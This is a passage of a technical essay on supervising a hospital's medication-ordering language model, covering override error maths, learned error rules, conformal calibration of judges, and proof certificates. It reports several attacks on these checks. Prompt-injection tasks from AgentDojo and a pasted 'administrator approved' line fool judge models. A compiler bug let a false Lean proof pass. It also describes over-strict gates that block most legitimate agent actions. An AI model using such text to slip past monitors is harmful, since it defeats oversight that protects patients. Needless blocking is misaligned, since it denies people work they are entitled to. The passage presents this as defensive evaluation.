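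The same test raises doubts about using a model's confidences as a solver's weights. When Cochinescu measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answers, a correct answer ranked above a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Measuring it by agreement among repeated answers raised this to 66%, though agreement can't reveal errors that the model repeats consistently. The result may not hold for larger models, but a hospital can run the same comparison on its own model before giving the confidences to a solver.

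*BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested how models revise their own beliefs as evidence arrives over several turns. It compared seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with an ideal probabilistic reasoner. Larger models inferred a hidden quantity better, but didn't reliably use what they had inferred to make better predictions.

The strongest recent models can combine evidence quite consistently. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether a model reaches the same conclusion when the same evidence arrives in a different order or combination. It reports deviations of 0.26 decibels for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5. On the usual decibel scale for odds, these would move a probability of 50% to about 51.5% and 53%, respectively. Among the models the researchers trained, the one with the most accurate probabilities was the least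 consistent.

Models are less steady under pressure in conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) challenged models on basic facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, using appeals to friendship and general arguments for scepticism but no evidence against the facts. Models available in February 2026 often resisted for longer than their October 2025 predecessors, but the researchers still got every model to abandon or suspend some of these claims. A hospital that wants to protect an allergy record should therefore do so in the store, where only authorised staff can lift the protection, and not by instructing the model to remember the allergy.

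## Working out whether overrides reduce errors

A supervisor can read records correctly, enforce its policy and retract what it should, and still make a hospital's orders worse on balance, because some of its overrides change orders that were right. Pollock, the philosopher who developed OSCAR, offers one argument for letting it override anyway.

Pollock divided thinking into explicit reasoning, which can deal with almost anything, and "quick and inflexible" modules, such as those that let a person catch a baseball. In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter on OSCAR, Pollock calls it a mark of rationality for an agent to override its modules when they conflict with its explicit reasoning. A rule layer on top of a learned model looks like the same arrangement.

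Pollock's slides *Rational Agents* are more cautious, and have reasoning override the modules only "as necessary". In *OSCAR*, Pollock says that the better reason should win a conflict, and that a reason's strength should match how reliable that kind of reasoning is. Reliability depends on circumstances, as the reliability of colour vision depends on the lighting. Explicit reasoning therefore has no automatic priority, since it can start from a false premise, as the deduction from the penicillin label did. The hospital's three rules are also much less flexible than the reasoning Pollock had in mind, while a language model can take in a whole page of notes. So the principle holds for a supervisor only if the supervisor is right more often than the model *when the two conflict*, and somebody has to measure whether it is.

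### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose the supervisor replaces every order it flags. Four quantities determine the effect on accuracy:

- *e* is the share of the model's orders that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong orders that the supervisor flags.
- *r* is the share of flagged wrong orders that it replaces with a correct one.
- *f* is the share of correct orders that it flags.

Wrong orders that become correct make up e·d·r of the total. Correct orders make up 1 − e, and the supervisor spoils a share f of them. The change in accuracy is therefore

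gain = e·d·r − (1 − e)·f.

If the supervisor replaces one wrong order with another, the count doesn't change. The formula assumes that any replacement for a correct order is wrong. If either of two antibiotics would work, some of these replacements are harmless and the loss is smaller than the formula gives.

Take 10,000 orders with d = 0.8, r = 0.7 and f = 0.02, and compare two models.

| | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 3% of the time |
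|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 1,000 | 300 |
| Wrong orders flagged | 800 | 240 |
| Wrong orders fixed | 560 | 168 |
| Correct orders spoiled | 180 | 194 |
| Net change | +380 | −26 |
| Accuracy afterwards | 93.8% | 96.7% |

The same supervisor helps the weaker model and slightly harms the better one, because the better model leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct orders to spoil. The supervisor breaks even at a model error rate of about 3.4%. At an error rate of 1%, it is worth having only if it flags fewer than 0.57% of correct orders; at 10%, the limit is 6.2%. A supervisor therefore has to raise fewer false alarms as the model improves. It may also catch a smaller share of errors, lowering d, because a better model may stop making the crude mistakes that rules detect most easily.

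In the 3% case, the supervisor's verdicts are right for 97.5% of orders and the model's orders are right only 97% of the time. Replacement still lowers accuracy, because overall reliability is the wrong comparison. Let p be the share of flagged orders that were wrong. Out of all flagged orders, the supervisor fixes a share p·r and spoils a share 1 − p, so it does more good than harm when

p > 1/(1 + r).

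When r = 0.7, overrides reduce errors only if at least 59% of the flagged orders are wrong. The actual share is 82% for the weaker model but only 55% for the better one.

This also helps to explain why BeliefBank's solver raised accuracy so much, since nearly half the statements its model accepted were false.

### When a miss and a false block do different harm

A supervisor that blocks an order doesn't have to find the right replacement, but it does have to weigh two kinds of harm. Let M be the harm of a miss and B the harm of a false block. If the chance that an order is unacceptable is p, blocking it is worthwhile when p·M > (1 − p)·B, or

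p > B/(B + M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, the supervisor should block any order with more than a 9% chance of being unacceptable. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the threshold is just under 5%. A doctor and a pharmacist who disagree about an old penicillin allergy label may therefore agree on how likely it is to be correct and differ only on how bad a miss would be compared with a false block. If 5% to 10% of such labels are correct, using a ratio of twenty instead of ten can change the decision from allowing the order to blocking it.

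For the better model above, the supervisor would block 240 wrong orders and 194 correct ones. If a false block and a missed error are equally harmful, blocking is slightly better than doing nothing, although replacing the same orders was slightly worse. If a false block does twice the harm of a miss, blocking is also worse than doing nothing. This could be the case when the drug is an urgent antibiotic and the error is a slightly high dose. A hospital should set the harms separately for each rule, and perhaps for each drug. It should also count the delay caused by blocking a wrong order, since that patient still needs treatment.

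### Rules about where a model goes wrong

The hospital's rules describe drugs and patients. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, learned rules that describe a model's mistakes instead. There are two kinds:

- A *detecting rule* rejects the model's label when a certain condition holds, leaving the label "unknown".
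- A *correcting rule* changes the label to a particular alternative when a condition holds.

People supply the candidate conditions for an override, and an algorithm chooses among them using examples with known answers. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) gives the example of a model that labels a car both "Toyota" and "US". One rule could reject "Toyota", and another could change it to "Dodge".

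They also prove how much a detecting rule can gain and lose. *Precision*, P, is the share of the model's uses of a label that are right. *Recall*, R, is the share of cases deserving the label that get it. Let s be the share of the model's uses of the label in which the condition holds, and q the share of *those* that are wrong. Rejecting the label whenever the condition holds has these effects:

- Precision changes by s/(1 − s) × (q − (1 − P)).
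- Recall falls by (1 − q) × s × R/P.

Precision rises exactly when q is greater than 1 − P, the model's usual error rate for that label. The proofs don't require the condition to be independent of anything else.

Suppose a model proposes amoxicillin 1,000 times and is right 900 times, while 1,200 patients should get it. Then precision P is 90% and recall R is 75%. The condition, that staff copied the allergy section of the note from an earlier admission, holds for 100 of the proposals, 60 of which are wrong. Rejecting all 100 leaves 900 proposals, of which 860 are right. Precision rises to 95.6%, and recall falls to 71.7%. The formulas give the same changes, a rise of 0.1/0.9 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5.6 points in precision and a fall of 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.75/0.9 = 3.3 points in recall.

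A detecting rule can never raise recall, because it only removes labels. It also depends on the population it came from. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition *distribution invariant* over a set of populations if, in every one of them, the model is no more precise than usual when the condition holds. They expect contradictions between labels to be distribution invariant. Copied notes might not be, if another hospital copies only sections that a pharmacist has checked.

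### Why correcting is harder than detecting

To be useful, a detecting rule only has to find cases where the model is wrong more often than usual, but a correcting rule has to find one alternative that is right more often than the model's original answer.

In the 100 flagged cases, amoxicillin is right for 40 patients. Suppose doxycycline is right for 25, clarithromycin for 20 and no antibiotic for 15. The flag is correct 60% of the time, but amoxicillin is still the best single choice. Switching everyone to doxycycline would correct 25 orders and make 40 correct ones wrong. The supervisor should send these cases to a pharmacist, because the order is probably wrong but no single replacement is more likely to be right.

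Shakarian and colleagues prove a related limit on relabelling. Changing cases to a new label can't raise that label's precision if it is right for them no more often than for the cases the model already gave it. Suppose the model already proposes doxycycline 500 times and is right 450 times, a precision of 90%. Adding the 100 switched cases, of which 25 are right, lowers the precision to 79% (475 of 600).

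The theorem is about precision for one label, not overall accuracy. If doxycycline were right for 45 of the 100 patients, its precision would still fall, to 82.5%, but the hospital would have five more correct orders than before. The decision to relabel should depend on how often the new label is right on the flagged cases compared with the old one.

With only two possible answers, this difficulty disappears, because rejecting one answer selects the other. In the formula for accuracy, r is then 1.

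### What the experiments found

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on networks that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, driving or travelling by bus or train. The rules' conditions were the outputs of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each kind of travel, and whether the speed exceeded the highest in the training data.

| Network | Flags that were real errors | Errors flagged | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
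|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 99.6% | 78.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCN with attention | 99.9% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 76.3% |
| CNN | 98.7% | 98.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

The rules found nearly all of the CNN's errors but did not improve its accuracy. If both sets of figures describe the same test data, the formula implies that the rules corrected about 7% of the errors they flagged for the first network, 5% for the second and at most about 1% for the CNN. Someone who saw only the detection scores would expect the rules to improve accuracy far more than they did.

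The rules helped more when Xi and colleagues left walking and driving out of the networks' training data and then tested on all five kinds of travel. Accuracy improved by 6.4% to 8.5%, even when the rules were built without examples of walking or driving. That fits the formula, since a model in unfamiliar conditions makes more errors for the rules to fix.

*Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* (Lee, Ngu and colleagues, 2024) tests rules for correcting networks that predict either "spike" or "no spike". The rules changed "no spike" to "spike" when certain other models predicted a spike. For cobalt, the best network's recall rose from 65% to 85%, while its precision fell from 82% to 80%. But the rules changed nothing for another cobalt network, which had 94% precision and only 19% recall. With only two possible answers, an error can be corrected once it is detected,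 but the rules still need conditions that detect it.

Learned rules can also improve the model itself. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) used images with both a broad label and a narrow one, such as "tank" and "T-72". Their rules detected errors better than a second neural network on all three datasets, though on one the lead was under two points. They then retrained the image models to follow the learned rules. Accuracy on narrow labels rose from 54.4% to 62.4% on military vehicles, from 57.7% to 60.1% on a set of everyday images, and from 85.8% to 86.3% on a third set. The model that was most accurate before retraining gained least, but with three different datasets that may be a coincidence.

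Another way to recover lost recall is to use several models. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) applies detecting rules to several models, then searches for the set of surviving predictions that covers the most objects while keeping contradictions below a limit. On 15 sets of simulated aerial images with different weather, accuracy was on average 16.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single model's. A follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), replaces the hand-picked conditions with a learned error detector and studies attacks in which a minority of the models agree on the same wrong label. Both papers use only detecting rules, not correcting rules. A hospital could do the equivalent by rejecting a doubtful order and checking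 whether a second model proposes one that passes.

### The price of fewer misses

Ray's enforceability theorem assumed that the facts a gate relies on are correct. Establishing some of those facts requires judgement, such as whether a sentence in a note describes an allergic reaction. In such cases, a gate might use a *judge*, a model that scores how likely an action is to break the policy, and block every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

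For a given judge, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and Ray calls the curve of these lowest rates the frontier. Each score has a ratio, which is the share of unacceptable orders that get that score divided by the share of acceptable orders that get it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, blocking the scores with the highest ratios first reaches the frontier, because it prevents the most misses for each false block.

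Here is an invented judge with three scores:

| Score | Unacceptable orders | Acceptable orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 3% | 23 |
| Medium | 20% | 17% | 1.2 |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 0.125 |

Blocking only the high-scoring orders gives 30% misses and 3% false blocks. Blocking the medium-scoring orders too gives 10% misses and 20% false blocks. To reduce misses to 5%, the gate would have to block half of the low-scoring orders at random, which would raise false blocks to 60%, and to eliminate misses it would have to block every order.

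No rule based on the same scores can beat this frontier. Adding information can improve on it, for example through a second judge that reads the drug chart, provided that judge separates orders the first one scores alike. Ray also warns against summarising a judge by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random violation above a random acceptable item, because two judges with the same AUC can have very different false-block rates at the miss rate a hospital needs.

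### A guarantee from past violations

To choose the threshold, Ray uses *conformal calibration*. Suppose the hospital wants the gate to miss at most a share δ of unacceptable orders:

1. Collect n unacceptable orders and have the judge score them.
2. Let k be (n + 1)·δ, rounded down.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If k is 0, block everything.

With 99 unacceptable orders and δ = 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new unacceptable order is of the same kind as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if its score takes one of the five lowest places, which has a 5% chance. This is true for any judge, even a useless one, and however the scores are distributed.

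The guarantee has limits that matter on a ward:

- The old and new violations have to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. A new model, a new drug or a change in how doctors write notes can break this.
- The 5% is an average over possible calibration samples. The threshold from one particular sample may do worse.
- It says nothing about false blocks, so a gate that blocks everything qualifies.
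- For a patient with 20 orders, keeping the chance of *any* miss below 5% this way means a target of 0.25% per order. The hospital then needs at least 399 known violations before it can do anything except block everything. Calibrating on whole hospital stays avoids this, but then the stays have to be exchangeable.

Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 short texts from AgentDojo, a test set for agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals an attacker might plant. With a 5% target, every judge blocked everything, because calibration used only half of the 35 violations, which was too few. With a 10% target, the Gemma 2 9B judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the acceptable tasks. AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 and didn't rise steadily with model size. The judges were given only the instructions, without the context a deployed gate would have.

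On a smaller set of 60 tool calls that Ray wrote and labelled, the share of acceptable calls blocked to meet the same 10% target depended heavily on the judge. A judge with an AUC of 0.53 blocked all of them, one with 0.92 blocked 58%, and one with 0.98 blocked 3%. A judge's performance on one set also doesn't carry over to another. Llama Guard 3, a model built to filter harmful content, caught 85% of the violations among the 60 calls but only 54% of the AgentDojo attacks, with about 10% false blocks both times.

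Calibration also doesn't protect against people who adapt to the judge. Ray added a short message to each violation saying that an administrator had already approved it, and kept the threshold fixed. The miss rate clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed slightly fewer violations, though that difference could be chance. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a line pasted into the notes that reads "dose agreed with consultant". The hospital could calibrate to a stricter target if it knew the largest rise in the miss rate that any such text could cause, but testing a few messages only gives a lower bound on that rise.

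### When blocking changes the next proposal

So far, we have treated each order as a separate case. But a model that receives feedback about a block will usually propose something else, and recordings made without a supervisor don't show what that would be.

Suppose two models produce identical records when nobody intervenes, and both propose clarithromycin for a patient on simvastatin. After the supervisor blocks that proposal, one model proposes doxycycline and the other proposes erythromycin, which is also dangerous with simvastatin. The supervisor then has to block the second model again, and could miss the error. Ray proves that no method can distinguish two such systems using only scores and recordings made without supervision, however many there are.

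The rule for blocking then needs another term. If p is the chance that the order is unacceptable, the supervisor should block when

p·M − (1 − p)·B ≥ Γ,

where Γ is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after letting the order through. With p = 0.2, M = 10 and B = 1, the left side is 1.2. Blocking is right unless it is likely to cause more than 1.2 units of extra trouble later. When Γ is 0, this is the earlier rule.

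The supervisor also works better if it remembers what it has blocked. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, an agent gets a second try after a block. The second proposal always has the same score, but it is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal scored high and 2% if it scored low. With the risk of a violation held to 5%, a supervisor that remembered the first score blocked an average of 0.55 acceptable proposals per episode. One that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with a fixed rule for each score blocked 1.14.

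Ray then ran a real agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter model, through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted attacks. Two judge models with 3 and 7 billion parameters supervised it at different thresholds.

| | No gate | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. This did the clearest harm in the 560 office-work episodes, where the judge blocked 85% of the calls and cut completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack had succeeded there without a gate. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 30 under the 7B judge, but the fall was not statistically significant across the different kinds of task.

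Static scores predicted these results poorly. Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.92 on the banking texts. But when it gated live banking tasks at its strictest setting, it blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while completed tasks fell from 41% to 33%.

In another run, Ray compared 389 episodes one by one with and without a gate. The 3B judge prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. For the 7B judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking makes the agent try other actions, some of which lead to a different attack. That is plausible, but chance probably explains some of the differences, since the same 389 episodes without a gate gave 45 successful attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second. A third run without a gate would have shown how many outcomes change by chance.

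These agents and most of the judges are small by today's standards. Better ones would surely change the results, but the whole loop needs testing whatever their size.

### Estimating the quantities

A hospital can start by running the supervisor on real orders without changing any of them, and recording what it would have done. Pharmacists then judge the model's order and the supervisor's proposed replacement without knowing which is which.

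They can find the net gain by reviewing only the flagged orders, because these include every fix and every spoiled order. In the 3% example, 434 of the 10,000 orders are flagged. The supervisor fixes 168 of these and spoils 194, and the other 72 are wrong either way. Even with 10,000 orders, a gap of 26 is too small to show whether the supervisor is harmful. If fixes and spoiled orders were equally likely, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The hospital would need roughly twice as many orders to be reasonably sure. In the 10% example, the gap of 380 is too large to plausibly be chance.

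To estimate how many errors the supervisor misses, the hospital needs to check a random sample of the orders the supervisor did *not* flag. In the 3% example, there are 9,566 of these and 60 are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about six errors. Finding six would be consistent with about 20 to 125 errors among all the unflagged orders, so d could be anywhere from roughly 66% to 92%. Without this sample, the hospital can't estimate e or d, so it can't predict what will happen when the model improves.

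The hospital should also count fixes and spoiled orders for each rule. Suppose the 434 flags break down like this:

| Rule | Fixed | Spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 120 | 20 | +100 |
| Daily dose | 40 | 24 | +16 |
| Allergy | 8 | 150 | −142 |
| All | 168 | 194 | −26 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the allergy-conflict rule. If the supervisor sent those conflicts to a pharmacist and kept replacing orders under the other two rules, the net effect would be +116.

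Before the supervisor goes live, three further steps follow from the results above:

1. Ask doctors and pharmacists how bad each kind of mistake is, and check whether the decision changes across the range of their answers.
2. If a judge sets the threshold, calibrate it on violations from the same ward and model, and report the false-block rate along with the miss rate. If the result is to block everything, the report should say so.
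3. Run the model and supervisor together on simulated patients, once with overrides and twice without. The second run without overrides shows how much the results vary by chance.

Once overrides take effect, nobody can observe what the blocked orders would have done. The hospital therefore has to log each original proposal, the supervisor's verdict and the model's next proposal, and pharmacists have to keep reviewing samples of both blocked and allowed orders. A randomised comparison gives stronger evidence. The supervisor could act by itself in randomly chosen wards, and in the others only alert a pharmacist, who decides. Comparing patients' outcomes between the two groups would reflect the effects of delays and changed proposals, which a count of single orders leaves out. The most dangerous drug interactions could stay blocked in every ward.

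The estimates no longer hold once the model, the rules or the patients change. If an update cut the model's error rate from 10% to 3%, this supervisor would go from reducing errors to slightly increasing them, even with its rules unchanged. A fall in the share of overrides that reviewers find justified gives an early warning. With r at 0.7, the supervisor should stop replacing orders by itself and refer them instead once that share drops below 59%.

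## Requiring evidence that a simple checker can verify

A more capable model makes fewer errors, and those that remain may be too subtle for the supervisor's rules to catch. But checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes a search, while confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A supervisor can therefore require the model to provide evidence with each output, and block any output whose evidence fails the check.

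Filtering outputs without checkable evidence has known limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### An untrusted producer and a small checker

In the 1970s, Robin Milner built LCF (Logic for Computable Functions), a program for proving theorems about other programs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Nada Amin, who wrote *reviser* and *defeater*, traces a general pattern to LCF: an untrusted producer supplies evidence, and a small trusted checker validates it.

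In Edinburgh LCF, "theorem" is a protected data type. Any program can store theorems and pass them around, but only a small core, the kernel, can create them. The kernel has one function for each rule of inference. For example, the function for modus ponens takes the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", and it fails on any other input.

People can write search programs of any complexity on top of this kernel. A faulty search program may run forever or find nothing, but it can't create a false theorem, because each step goes through the kernel. The search programs are therefore outside the trusted base. Lean instead stores the whole proof for its kernel to check, so a second checker can check it later.

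### A certificate for one order

Suppose the model orders "up to 1 gram of paracetamol as needed, at least six hours between doses", and the cap is 4 grams in any 24 hours. Nurses could follow this order in endlessly many ways, so the supervisor can't test them one by one. The model instead submits this certificate:

1. Version 212 of the patient's record lists no other source of paracetamol.
2. Each dose is at most 1 gram (from the order).
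3. Doses are at least 6 hours apart (from the order).
4. In any five consecutive doses, the first and last are at least 4 × 6 = 24 hours apart (from 3).
5. No 24-hour period, counting its start but not its end, contains more than four doses (from 4).
6. No such period contains more than 4 × 1 = 4 grams (from 1, 2 and 5).

The checker compares the first three lines with the record and the order, and confirms that version 212 is still current. For the other lines, it repeats the arithmetic and confirms that each step uses an approved rule. If the model had ordered doses five hours apart, line 4 would give 20 hours and line 5 wouldn't follow. If the model wrote "24" anyway, the checker would reject the multiplication.

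The checker needs to read the order and the record directly, because otherwise the model could certify one order and send another. It doesn't need information about how the model chose the dose. If the patient also takes a cold remedy that nobody recorded, the certificate is still valid, but its first line doesn't protect the patient.

### A proof by a far stronger prover

Producing an answer can take far more computation than checking it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which some of the lower bounds for belief revision relied, is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every case in 2^(εn) steps.

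In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released AI-generated proofs that the hypothesis is false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below εn for any fixed ε.

OpenAI's model found its proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16, and the company verified it with Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The public announcement came nine days after the verification. Lean's kernel contains no complexity theory and only had to check that each step followed the rules. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but that bound is still strong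 enough to refute the hypothesis.

Other Lean proofs from 2026 are far too long for a person to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich didn't yet understand that proof, but said in Texas Public Radio's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does.

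A proof can pass a checker without explaining anything. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking. A doctor whose order the supervisor has blocked may feel the same way. The doctor can read the six lines about paracetamol, but if a certificate runs to thousands of lines, the hospital will need a separate explanation, which the checker won't have verified.

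People can also easily read too much into a verified statement. The refutation describes what happens as n grows without limit. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated when the algorithm's proven bound would beat the best existing methods. Even after improvements, and with only one clause per variable, the crossover comes at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the algorithm won't make a hospital's solver run any faster.

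The refutation also removed a premise from hundreds of published results. Brunner and colleagues found that slightly weaker versions of many of them still follow from an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This hypothesis is equivalent to saying that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. In a truth maintenance system, these weaker conclusions would have a justification that doesn't depend on the withdrawn premise.

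### What the checker takes for granted

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a "proof" a few lines long that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploits a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

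The kernel was not at fault, but the proof used an option called *native_decide*, which accepts the result of running compiled code and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's developers have fixed the mismatch, but other compiler errors could have the same effect.

Lean can list every assumption behind a proof, and the list for this one included an extra axiom for the compiled result. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the real proof of the theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved gaps. A supervisor should likewise keep a list of permitted assumptions and reject any certificate that uses others, even if the proof checks.

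A second checker written by different people gives some protection against mistakes in the first. Anthropic used both Lean and a checker called nanoda for a proof of Valiant's conjecture, which is about how much computation it takes to calculate a quantity called the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Lean doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and a second checker wouldn't either.

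### Rice's theorem and the cost of refusing

Suppose the model also writes small programs that calculate doses for infusion pumps. The hospital wants software that reads any such program and decides whether it could ever output more than 4 grams. Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules this out. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it and others don't, no software can decide for every program whether that program has it.

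The proof for the dose limit is short. Assume that a perfect decider D exists, and take any program M.

1. Write a program Q that first runs M and then, if M stops, outputs 5 grams.
2. Q exceeds the limit exactly when M stops.
3. D's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether M ever stops.

No program can determine this for every M, so D can't exist. A real pump has finite memory, which makes the question decidable in principle, but the number of possible states is usually much too large to search.

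When a program comes with a certificate, the checker only has to determine whether a particular finite text is a valid proof that the program is safe, not whether the program is safe. It can always do this by going through the text line by line. The supervisor refuses any program whose proof is missing or invalid. It refuses some safe programs as a result, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the proof rules are sound.

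For any sound checker, some safe programs have no certificate that it would accept. Suppose every safe program had one. We could then take any program and run two searches side by side, checking all possible certificates for one the checker accepts and all possible inputs for one that produces a dose above 4 grams. One search would eventually succeed, and we would learn whether the program is safe. Rice's theorem rules out any method that can do this for every program.

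The model can often avoid the refusal by submitting a version of the program with a final step that reduces any output above 4 grams to 4 grams. If the original never exceeded the limit, the new version gives the same doses, and the proof that it respects the limit is one line long. This works when a program can test each output as it appears, but it doesn't help with a property such as "the dose will relieve the pain".

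For medication orders, the number of correct orders blocked depends on how often the model can prove that a correct order is acceptable. Suppose 300 of 10,000 orders are wrong and none of those gets a valid certificate. If the model certifies 90% of the 9,700 correct orders, the supervisor blocks the other 970 along with the 300 wrong ones. By the earlier calculation, this is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a false block (970/300). If the model certifies 99%, the supervisor blocks only 97 correct orders, and a miss needs to do only about 0.3 times as much harm as a false block.

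These refusals can be very common. The document-checking service that An and colleagues tested approved only 15% of correct answers. But a model that gets better at writing proofs will cause fewer false blocks, even if the checker stays the same. Until then, the hospital can send uncertified orders to a pharmacist, so that a correct order is only delayed.

### Evidence before a change of belief

A supervisor can ask for evidence before revising a belief, too. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, studied groups of language models that discuss a question and may change their answers merely because others disagree. The protocol works as follows:

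1. Before the discussion, designers write a contract. It lists triggers, which are conditions on the evidence, and the change of belief that each one permits. It also specifies a fallback.
2. Messages may carry pieces of evidence, such as a signed test result or a retrieved passage. A program called the router, which holds the official beliefs, checks each piece's format and origin.
3. If the valid evidence satisfies a trigger, the router makes the permitted change and stores a certificate identifying the evidence.
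4. Otherwise the router applies the fallback, which may lower its confidence but can't change which answer it ranks highest.

Alqithami proves that messages without valid evidence can't change the leading answer, no matter how many arrive or how confident they sound. In the hospital, a trigger for adding a penicillin allergy might be a signed test result or a pharmacist's entry describing a reaction. A line pasted into the notes that reads "allergy ruled out by consultant" wouldn't satisfy that trigger, and presumably wouldn't satisfy one for removing an allergy either.

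On 3,000 cases from KAIROS, a test of peer pressure among language models, the protocol kept its answers when the messages contained no evidence. This result mostly confirms that the software implements the theorem. A second test used 200 scientific claims for which evidence was available. The protocol reached 53.0% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for the raw baseline and 61.5% for a system that answered from retrieved documents without the protocol. The protocol changed 20 wrong answers to right ones and 12 right answers to wrong ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

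The protocol therefore prevented unsupported changes without clearly improving accuracy. A signature shows who issued the evidence, but the evidence may still be false. Strict triggers also exclude true reports. If the patient's sister calls to report an allergy and no trigger covers family members, the router will keep ranking "no allergy" first. The fallback should at least reduce confidence in that ranking, and the medication rules should then refer the case to a pharmacist.

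### Checking an edit by its consequences

A program can check an edit to a set of rules without separate evidence if it can work out everything that follows from the edited rules. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) applies this to small theories built from the Gene Ontology, a database of what the products of genes do. A language model supplies a missing fact or rule, or an exception to a rule, and a program then computes the theory's predictions before and after the edit.

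For an exception, write E for the set of predictions before the edit, E′ for the set afterwards, and q for the prediction that an observation has contradicted. The released version of the test accepts a permitted edit if

E \ E′ = {q},

which means that q disappears and every other prediction survives. New predictions don't matter. The program accepts any edit that meets this condition, so the model doesn't have to match a reference answer.

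Suppose a hospital's rules predict that each of four adults can take the standard dose of a drug. Patients 1 and 2 have kidney failure, and the drug builds up to a harmful level in patient 1. Cooper and colleagues are also developing a stricter test, in which the designers specify which other predictions should disappear along with q.

| Exception covers | Predictions withdrawn | Released test | Stricter test |
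|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 only | Patient 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Patients with kidney failure | Patients 1 and 2 | Fail | Pass |
| All adults | All four | Fail | Fail |

The released test rewards the exception that leaves patient 2 in danger. It also rejects the medically useful exception, because it treats patient 2's prediction as one to preserve. The stricter test corrects this, but only because someone has already decided that patient 2 belongs with patient 1.

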